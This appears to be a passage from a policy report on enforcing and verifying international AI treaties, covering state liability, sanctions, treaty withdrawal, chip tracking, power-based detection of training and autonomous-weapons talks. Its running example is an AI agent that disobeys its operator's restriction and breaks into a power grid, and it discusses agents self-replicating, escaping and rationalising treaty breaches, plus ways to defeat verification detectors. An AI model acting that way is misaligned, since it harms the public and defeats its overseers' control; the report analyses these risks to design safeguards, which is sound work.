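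Due diligence also depends on what a state could have done. Martin and Kelly argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (November 2026) that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right, a home state that imposed no such constraints could hardly claim it had no means of preventing the blackout.

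Other proposals would make the company pay. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to hold AI companies accountable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability suits cases in which an agent disobeyed, because the laboratory couldn't defend itself by showing that it had told the agent to use only public data.

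A nine-hour blackout could cost far more than a small laboratory is worth, so *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws models of pooled compensation from nuclear power and environmental law. The weakness of the nuclear model is that states can stay outside it. Conventions on nuclear liability had existed since the 1960s, but the Soviet Union had not joined any of them before Chernobyl, and it paid nothing to the countries where the fallout landed.

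### What the injured state could claim

If the injured state proves its case, the home state must end any continuing breach, offer guarantees against repetition if the circumstances require them, and make full reparation. Reparation here would mostly mean money for repairs and provable lost profits, plus an acknowledgement or apology. Article 39 reduces the sum if the injured state's negligence contributed to the damage, for example by leaving a known flaw in the grid's software unrepaired for a year. A state that wins its case may still not be paid. Albania refused to pay what the ICJ awarded the United Kingdom in the Corfu Channel case, and the two governments settled only in the 1990s.

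Many breaches of a red line would have no obvious victim. An agent might copy itself to a foreign server and do nothing further, or a laboratory might secretly train a forbidden model. Article 48 allows any party to demand an end to a breach if the treaty protects a collective interest. Under Article 42, every other party counts as injured if the breach "radically" changes the position of them all, as when a state secretly rearms in breach of a disarmament treaty. A treaty on AI should state which of its prohibitions Article 42 covers in this way, because an injured state has a clearer right to retaliate than other parties do.

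### From fines to the Security Council

National law offers the quickest remedy and is normally the only enforcement that reaches the people who made the decisions. In 2005 a Dutch court sentenced the businessman Frans van Anraat to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes because he had sold Iraq the raw material for mustard gas in the 1980s. Licensing works faster than prosecution. In April 2018 the United States barred its companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had violated American sanctions on Iran and North Korea and then broken the settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump intervened on its behalf, and in July the government lifted the ban after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine. A home state that depends on its AI laboratory for growth or defence would be tempted to be even more lenient.

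A treaty body's finding at least establishes the facts. In April 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. The finding came three years after the attacks and didn't stop anything by itself, but it gave other states a common basis for acting.

A year later, the OPCW's member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization, but Syria lost little that it valued. An AI treaty could have more leverage if membership brought something useful, such as access to advanced chips or shared safety research. It would have the least leverage over the states that supply those benefits, which also have the leading laboratories.

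The injured state can also act alone. It may always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. It may also take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts, such as suspending a trade agreement, done in response to another state's wrong. The commission's articles allow countermeasures only to induce compliance. Countermeasures must be proportionate, as reversible as possible, and free of force. Except in urgent cases, the injured state must first call on the other side to comply and offer to negotiate. In 1978 France stopped a Pan Am flight that it thought violated an aviation agreement, and the United States prepared to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles. The two governments went to arbitration before the ban began, and the tribunal accepted the American measure as proportionate.

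Cyberattacks are harder cases than that dispute, in which friendly governments agreed on the facts. In July 2020 the EU sanctioned a Russian military unit for NotPetya and for attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. In April 2022, hackers whom Western governments link to the same unit tried to cause another blackout in Ukraine. Chatham House (2026) finds important limits on international law's ability to constrain and punish hackers who work as proxies for states.

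Countermeasures are risky in the blackout case because they are lawful only against a state that has actually committed a wrong. If the home state turns out not to be responsible, the injured state has itself broken the law by taking them. Yet the injured state may need to break into the laboratory's servers to stop the agent during the blackout. Article 25, on necessity, would be a better defence. It doesn't require the home state to be at fault, but the intrusion must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the home state.

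A treaty body can refer a breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. It imposed them on North Korea in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. China and the United States also have vetoes, so referral would be of little use against either. The United States used its veto this way in 1986 to block a resolution calling on it to comply with the Nicaragua judgment.

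### Pressure on states that stay outside

A laboratory could avoid all this by moving to a country that hasn't joined the treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, faced the same problem. From 1990, its parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries that hadn't joined, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries. They also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. An outsider that could show it was meeting the protocol's limits could trade as if it had joined.

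The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. Trade restrictions were part of the reason, but companies had also developed substitutes, and China and India joined after the parties agreed in 1990 on a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

Chips are the natural equivalent for AI, since few countries can make advanced ones and MIRI's draft would already deny them to outsiders. Software is much harder to stop at a border. The Montreal parties considered banning goods made with the controlled chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent, and decided it wasn't feasible. A ban on goods designed with a forbidden AI model would face the same problem. Governments could more easily restrict the model itself. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional on standards for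 AI agents.

Outsiders may also see such pressure as a way of keeping them behind. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that a system designed by advanced economies and presented to everyone else is unlikely to win the cooperation it needs. The Montreal Protocol addressed a similar complaint with its fund and longer deadlines for developing countries. An AI treaty that copied only the protocol's trade restrictions would leave out these measures, which also helped it succeed.

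### Leaving the treaty

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party withdraw if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that the withdrawal needed only one more day to take effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency referred the matter to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006. The treaty's parties have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

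The notice period is meant to give other states time to respond, but three months may be too short when a large data centre could train a forbidden model in hours. A longer period helps only if inspections continue throughout. The treaty should also require any suspended notice to start again from the beginning, to rule out North Korea's tactic. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, leaving a treaty doesn't cancel responsibility for earlier breaches, so the home state couldn't escape the blackout claim by withdrawing the next day.

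What a departing state takes with it is harder to deal with. MIRI's draft would make the state give up its larger chip clusters, but a government determined to leave might refuse. Trained models are even harder to deal with, because the state could hide copies of the weights. An exit clause can delay a departure and make it visible, but it can't take away the knowledge the state gained as a member.

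### Force against a dangerous project

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The nine-hour blackout would probably not count as an armed attack, particularly if nobody intended it. A foreign project to train a dangerous model fits the Charter's wording even less. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but a training run may not be part of any plan to attack.

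In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, arguing that this prevented a nuclear threat. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the Charter but imposed no penalty. Iraq went on to pursue nuclear weapons in secret and on a larger scale. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors. In both cases, the attacks destroyed buildings but made it harder for outsiders to know what remained.

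MIRI's draft would nevertheless permit parties to attack a superintelligence project as a last resort, including in countries outside the treaty. That permission would have little legal effect against outsiders, because a treaty can't take away the rights of states that haven't joined it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter also override those under any other treaty. There is some precedent for allowing intervention among parties. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Union has never used that right against a government's will, and lawyers dispute whether it could do so without the Security Council's authorization.

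Supporters of a written clause can argue that governments that fear extinction will consider force with or without one. A clause would warn a secret developer in advance, and it could require the attacker to try gentler measures first and publish its evidence. A government that knows exactly what would provoke an attack is also less likely to provoke one by accident.

But a clause on force would also give states a pretext to attack. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that did not exist, and evidence about software would be even easier to misread. The threat of force isn't credible against the two leading AI powers, since both have nuclear weapons. It would therefore apply only to weaker countries, which would then have less reason to join. Negotiators would do better to leave force to the UN Charter and set out the steps that come before it, with short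 deadlines for sharing evidence, answering an accusation and referring the dispute to the Security Council.

### Punishing defection by more than it gains

All these penalties may look small compared with the gain from a breach. A state that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance won't be deterred by losing a vote. If it values that dominance at 100 and sees a one in four chance of punishment, a penalty will deter it only if the state's loss would exceed 400, which is the gain divided by the chance of punishment.

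Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement that defectors should suffer more than they gain. The punishment would come mainly from the future superintelligence, not from the signatories. If it shares ordinary human values and learns that its makers broke a widely endorsed promise, it could refuse to reward them or punish them. The agreement would probably be in its training data, so its makers would struggle to hide it. Manheim sees this as a low-effort addition to other agreements, which would still have to set the rules. He claims only that it would shift incentives at least marginally.

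The argument works well if the superintelligence has decent values, because it might punish its makers, or if it has bad values, because it would be a disaster for them anyway. The argument is doubtful if the system is loyal to its makers and indifferent to their promises. Manheim calls this self-defeating because nobody could trust such a system. A government racing for dominance may well disagree, since it would be trying to build a loyal system.

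The signatories would need a special rule in the treaty to punish a breach themselves, because general international law permits countermeasures only to bring a state back into compliance, and only in proportion to the injury. States could agree in advance to automatic penalties, such as several years without imported chips, but to deter a breach, the penalty would have to outweigh a gain that the defector may think is almost unlimited.

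### Agents built to follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes preventing breaches by having states build agents that follow instructions except where these would violate a designated treaty. The treaty's text would be a fixed limit on what an agent may do, much as AI companies already train models on written principles. Because agents can handle long documents, negotiators could write far more detailed treaties than usual, with separate rules for particular military bases or undersea cables.

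An official who receives an illegal order may refuse it, leak it or worry about prosecution, but an agent that is merely loyal does none of these things. The article cites experiments in which machines carried out dishonest requests much more often than people did. Other states would also struggle to tell whether an agent had broken a treaty by accident or on orders, and might assume it was ordered to. Built-in limits could reassure those states while requiring less intrusive inspections.

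The article concedes that present-day agents are too brittle for this. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, and a skilled agent might produce a legal excuse too sophisticated for its overseers to detect. It might even argue that the treaty binds only states, not agents. The article would prevent that argument by naming the agents in the treaty and attributing their acts to the states that deploy them.

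The paper largely leaves private companies' agents for later work, although it suggests that a treaty could oblige states to require the same design for them by law, which would cover the laboratory in the example. But the laboratory's agent broke into the grid despite an instruction to use only public data. Training the agent to follow a treaty would have helped only if it followed the treaty more reliably than it followed its operator.

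## How compliance could be verified

Verification means gathering and judging evidence that a party broke the treaty, and it has to happen before anyone can apply a penalty. The evidence differs greatly from one red line to another. A large training run leaves physical traces in chips and power use. A dangerous capability shows up only in tests of the model, if at all, and the only evidence of a forbidden use may be logs and the people it harmed.

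In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies said in a joint statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Engineers have since described the first pilots of such tools, and researchers have tried some verification methods on real chips.

### What a verifier has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that a verifier has to check:

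- the computing work that a party declared really took place as described;
- the declared models, data and code comply with the rules;
- known data centres are not doing undeclared work;
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips that could serve as one.

A party that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, a sensible cheat would build a hidden data centre and have an 80% chance of going undetected.

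The framework covers work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. That suits a limit on the largest training runs, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, sets much lower limits. Even 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips working for two months at 40% utilisation perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the draft's threshold for banned runs and 400 times its threshold for monitored ones.

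Red lines on uses and behaviour are even harder to verify, because a cyberattack or an escaped agent may need only a single server. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think states can't yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They expect the same effort to raise the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons only from "very limited" to "limited". They consider robust agreements against creating cyberweapons infeasible, because states can develop and stockpile such weapons in secret. This is another reason to prohibit the release of self-spreading programs rather than their development.

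### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines what the United States and China could check about each other. It reports that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up a registry of chip owners and locations in less than a year. The registry would show how much computing power companies have, but not how they use it.

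A treaty's chip registry would be hard to compile because millions of AI chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, lists purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia among the likely routes. If the registry missed even 4,500 chips, 1% of the smuggling estimate, they could together complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about six days, assuming they were as fast as H100s.

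Trusted servers can also help to show where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Beijing can't pass for one in Singapore. The main weakness is that someone could extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies and put it in another device near the server. This method can't locate a chip that stays offline, but the chip's failure to reply would give inspectors a reason to visit.

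This method is cheap and reveals only a chip's rough location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one of whom Tavenner interviewed, compared five kinds of location check. They found that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

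Those studies were about catching smugglers. A government can extract a chip's key by taking the chip apart in a well-equipped laboratory, and Scher and Thiergart expect timed signals to need two to four years of development to withstand that kind of opponent. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. If it passes, the United States will gain experience with detecting smuggling, which is easier than detecting cheating by a government.

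### Inspectors in the data centre

A registry begins with what owners declare, and in a brief, the United Nations (2025) stresses that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, compare serial numbers with the registry and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such visits could begin within a year, and joint monitoring of everything entering or leaving a site within two years.

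Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 registered chips are missing, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of revealing that at least one is missing. If only 10 are missing, inspectors would have to check about 2,600 for the same chance. Small thefts from many sites could therefore add up unnoticed unless cameras monitored the exits.

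Inspectors inside a building learn about its layout, suppliers and security, and a government will resist inspection much harder if the building also houses military computers. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment from the start. Inspections also can't find an undeclared site. Nuclear inspectors can swab a wall for traces of uranium, but an AI chip looks like any other computer part from a distance.

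### Telling training from other work

Counting chips doesn't show how they are used. The same chip can train a new model or run an existing one (inference), and a treaty may forbid training while allowing inference.

Scher and Thiergart favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips repeatedly send one another corrections to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of corrections at two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Chips that answer questions in text send and receive far less data, so a data centre could still do this work with its chips in groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables.

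The equipment for this exists, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But the slow connections would hamper lawful work with images and video, and a developer could get round them with training methods that exchange less data. Groups of 128 chips are also too large for MIRI's limits, since one group of H100s at 40% utilisation could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months.

A data centre's power use can also reveal a large training run. The chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on a data centre's supply and presents software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The software detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. An operator who varied the work in each step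 as much as possible could hide up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computation.

Making cheating two or three times as expensive is impressive for a simple meter. However, the power data was modelled rather than measured at a working data centre, and other workloads with a similar rhythm also trigger the detector. The day-long test has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so a verifier watching 1,000 data centres would have to investigate about one innocent operator every day.

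Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a related method on real hardware in November. He recorded 23.4 hours of work with a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. His detector learned what the permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. Older detectors learned from examples of training and could miss training under an unfamiliar disguise. One was 98% accurate on ordinary work but caught only 43% of training under a particular disguise. Kimpson's detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

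The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with a sensor on each of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Verifiers would have to ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, as would happen in a large training run.

A cheat would do best to corrupt the recording that the detector learns from. When Kimpson left an innocent activity out of the recording, the detector raised alarms almost constantly, so a verifier would notice the mistake. When he added training to the recording, the detector could fail without any sign. In one case, 18 stretches of training among 340 of permitted work were enough to make it miss every stretch of one kind of hidden training. It still flagged over 99% of undisguised training, so a verifier who tested it with an obvious example would have been falsely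 reassured. The experiment used a small model on a single chip, and no operator tried to outwit this particular detector.

Verifiers can get stronger evidence that the declared work happened by having some of it repeated. The operator first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from its code, data and results. The string reveals none of these, but it would no longer match if the operator later changed the record. Verifiers then choose parts of the recorded work, and a computer that both sides trust repeats them to check that the results match.

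This requires the operator to hand over its code and model weights, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and inspect but whose data neither can read, though they list making a realistic plan for one as an unsolved problem.

Even if inspectors could check all declared work perfectly, some computing time would remain unexplained. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s can account for 98% of its computing. The remaining 2% is equivalent to 200 chips running for the whole period. In a year, at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, two and a half times MIRI's threshold for a ban. A treaty with such a low limit would need very precise accounts from every large data centre.

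### Hardware that resists tampering

Chips can also record their own work. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. In principle, a verifier could confirm that a training run complied with a treaty without learning anything else about it. But both sides would have to trust that the manufacturer had not left a backdoor, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They expect new built-in features to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

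Separate monitoring devices are easier to trust because they can be simpler, and two rival governments could build them together with older manufacturing methods. Harack and colleagues think several months of concentrated work might be enough to produce some of them. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a sealed case, and another year to manufacture it in quantity and fit it to existing chips. The longer estimate is safer for a treaty because each government's experts will want time to attack the device before relying on it.

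*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the line that carries all declared traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Verifiers could record a fingerprint of everything that passes through it. An undeclared second cable would defeat the method, so physical inspections would also be needed.

A few of these ideas have reached the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot the firm is building to tap the network of a rack of H200 chips and repeat the chips' work.

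Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had called for such exercises. Amodo has a commercial interest in verification, so the team's results will be more informative than a company's own demonstration. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, likewise concludes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

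### Testing the right model

Evaluators have to test a model to learn whether it could help someone make a nerve agent, because none of this equipment can show that. They also have to know that the model they test is the one the company uses, since a state could submit a weaker version. Secure hardware could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model in service. MIRI expects basic versions of this soon, but doubts that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

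The developer doesn't want its weights to leak, and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal questions that the developer could train the model to answer, or that contain dangerous knowledge about weapons. Harack and colleagues recommend that states keep part of their tests secret. The developer would then need some assurance that the secret tests measure what the evaluator claims.

Evaluations can begin now, although passing a test is much weaker evidence of compliance than failing one is of a violation. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) thinks the gap is widening and calls for public, standardised testing tools. Even with better tests, evaluators would miss any model that a state kept hidden.

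### When only logs and victims remain

To enforce a ban on a use or a behaviour, a verifier has to find out what a system did on a particular occasion. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* describes records that reveal any later alteration and show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let outsiders confirm some of these facts without seeing the model's weights. Such records would help show whether an agent had evaded its operator's restrictions. They could also expose customers' private requests, so a treaty should limit what verifiers may ask. The records would not cover someone who runs a model on a private server and chooses not to keep any.

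Baker and colleagues suggest that monitored chips could partly address unauthorised copying by keeping a model's weights encrypted so that only other monitored chips could read them. A stolen or escaped copy would then be useless elsewhere. This needs secure hardware that engineers are still developing, and it can't recover weights that a company has already published.

### Staff, informants and spies

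Whistleblowers and interviews can provide evidence on almost any red line, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use. Their value depends heavily on how many people know about a breach. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 500 informed staff has a 99% chance of being exposed that year. With 20 informed staff, the chance is 18%. A government can reduce the chance further by choosing loyal staff and threatening those who might report.

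Interviewers can compare employees' separate accounts for inconsistencies, but well-prepared employees may lie successfully. Employees also know trade secrets, so they need a confidential channel that accepts only reports about possible treaty breaches.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres without anyone's permission. Satellites show construction, cooling equipment and power lines, though analysts struggle to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart think a search may be effective for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. A site with 50,000 H100s uses about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, sixteen chips use only about 22 kilowatts, as much as three home car chargers. Agencies are reluctant to reveal their sources, which makes it hard for other parties to judge an accusation.

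### Which red lines could be verified

In the table, "now" means that a method could provide useful evidence today, even if a determined state might defeat it.

| Red line | Now | After known engineering work | No known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs on thousands of chips | Registries, inspections, satellites, informants | Power and network monitoring, repeated work, secure hardware | – |
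| Training on a few hidden chips | Informants | Location checks on new chips | Reliably finding chips already in circulation |
| Forbidden AI research | Interviews, whistleblowers | – | Detecting a small, loyal group |
| Models that help make chemical or biological weapons | Tests that reveal the ability | Proof that evaluators tested the model in service | Proving that a model lacks the ability |
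| Secret development of cyberweapons | Occasional informants or intelligence | – | Any robust check |
| Release of self-spreading programs | Copies on victims' computers | – | Quick, certain identification of who released them |
| Unauthorised self-replication | Access records, inspections | Weights that only monitored chips can read | Controlling weights already published |
| Systems that humans cannot stop | Shutdown drills | Records that reveal tampering | Proving that shutdown will work in every emergency |
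| AI control of nuclear launch | – | – | Showing that a human exercised real judgement |

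## Whether states would agree: autonomous weapons and the US-China talks

Even a verifiable prohibition is useless if the states that matter won't accept it. Two sets of talks tested their willingness in the same week of November 2026. In Geneva, the parties to a weapons convention had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. In Shenzhen, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI, and an American official described on returning home an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. American diplomats in Geneva had resisted binding rules on much the same subject all autumn.

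### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human choosing each one. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework whose rules are in five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A treaty on autonomous weapons would become the sixth protocol.

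Most supporters favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a version that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't adequately predict, and those designed to attack people. Armies could keep other autonomous weapons if they limited the kinds of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and if a human could supervise and intervene.

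A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would stay lawful, since it fires at objects in a small area and the crew can switch it off. A drone that searches a city for anyone its software takes for a fighter would be illegal. A drone is harder to classify if its pilot picks out a tank, enemy jamming then cuts the radio link, and the drone finishes the attack by itself. A human chose the target, but nobody can call off the strike if an ambulance pulls up beside the tank. A rule that let a drone continue for, for example, 30 seconds after losing contact would permit this attack, while a rule that a human must always be able to intervene would forbid it. Both armies in Ukraine constantly jam each other's drones, so negotiators would have to address this case.

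### What the United States and Russia removed

In September 2026 an expert group of the CCW's parties agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The elements are not binding, but later negotiators were supposed to build on them. The group's working drafts from 2024 and 2025 described an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without human intervention, and called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context.

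American and Russian diplomats weakened the text over about 15 hours in a closed session, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). They removed a requirement that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and a duty on users to take ethical considerations into account. They also removed a requirement that humans verify AI-identified targets before a strike. The two governments had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

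Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that the result could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control. That somewhat overstates the deletion's effect, because the laws of war still require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. But they don't explicitly require a human to do the checking, whereas the deleted provision would have.

The same investigation reported that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If checking a target takes a person half an hour, 1,000 targets require 500 hours of work, which about 21 analysts on duty around the clock could do in a day. A large military could staff those checks for planned strikes, but it would lose some speed and the freedom to decide for itself when a check was necessary. No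 one can check a new target that a drone finds after losing its radio link, and this may be the use that armies most want to protect.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed in October that the CCW's parties negotiate a protocol over 25 days of meetings in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

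On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, but not China, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Support for a ban is somewhat weaker than the vote suggests, since the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. About 130 countries have signalled support for a treaty.

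The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. A clear majority still backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to be completed by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that proposal was scaled back.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What the change gave up |
|---|---|---|
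| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | – |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" | Agreement on the kind of talks and their goal |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" | Most of the commitment to new rules |
| Friday night | An instrument with both binding and non-binding elements | The promise that the whole result would be law |
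| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any decision on whether it would bind |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions | A mandate to negotiate, and the bans themselves |

The conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A later meeting could still adopt the result as a binding protocol, but the United States or Russia could block it. Løvold openly favours a treaty and holds both governments responsible. Russia raised most of the objections he describes from the final night, although the American delegation had helped to weaken earlier drafts and had voted against negotiations three weeks before.

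### Disputes about definitions and disputes about willingness

Some of the arguments over autonomous weapons are about what words mean. "Reliable" doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, and software that recognises tanks well in a desert may do badly in a town. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, while many other governments prefer "meaningful human control", and neither phrase determines whether the jammed drone is lawful. Delegates in November didn't know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework. Better drafting could settle these disputes. For example, a treaty could require tests in the conditions where an army plans to use the weapon and set a maximum rate of mistaken targets.

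The decisive disputes were about states' willingness to agree. The seven-country proposal contained no specific prohibitions, so a government that only disliked a definition could have agreed to negotiate, argued for a better one, and still declined to ratify the outcome. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" itself, and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States and Russia had both said they preferred voluntary guidelines. The deleted rule on verifying targets was also clear, so vagueness doesn't explain its removal.

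Russia's refusal is surprising because it could have vetoed the text at any point in a negotiation by consensus. It may not have wanted to spend two years objecting. It may also have feared that the other states would finish a good text and take it to a forum where Russia had no veto, as governments did with landmines.

### How the Mine Ban Treaty got round a veto

Under the CCW's consensus practice, a decision passes only if no party objects. This ensures that the states that own the weapons have accepted any rule that emerges, but it also lets a single government block any proposal. The CCW's parties haven't adopted a new protocol since 2003.

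In May 1996, governments agreed on tighter rules for landmines but not on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign one. Austria wrote the first drafts. Only governments that endorsed the goal of a ban could take full part in the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997, where decisions could be made by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay, among other things. The other governments refused, and the United States declined to sign. In December, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which entered into force in March 1999.

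The treaty has about 160 parties, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined, but some of them changed their behaviour anyway. International trade in antipersonnel mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty was not the only cause, because the United States had already banned exports in 1992.

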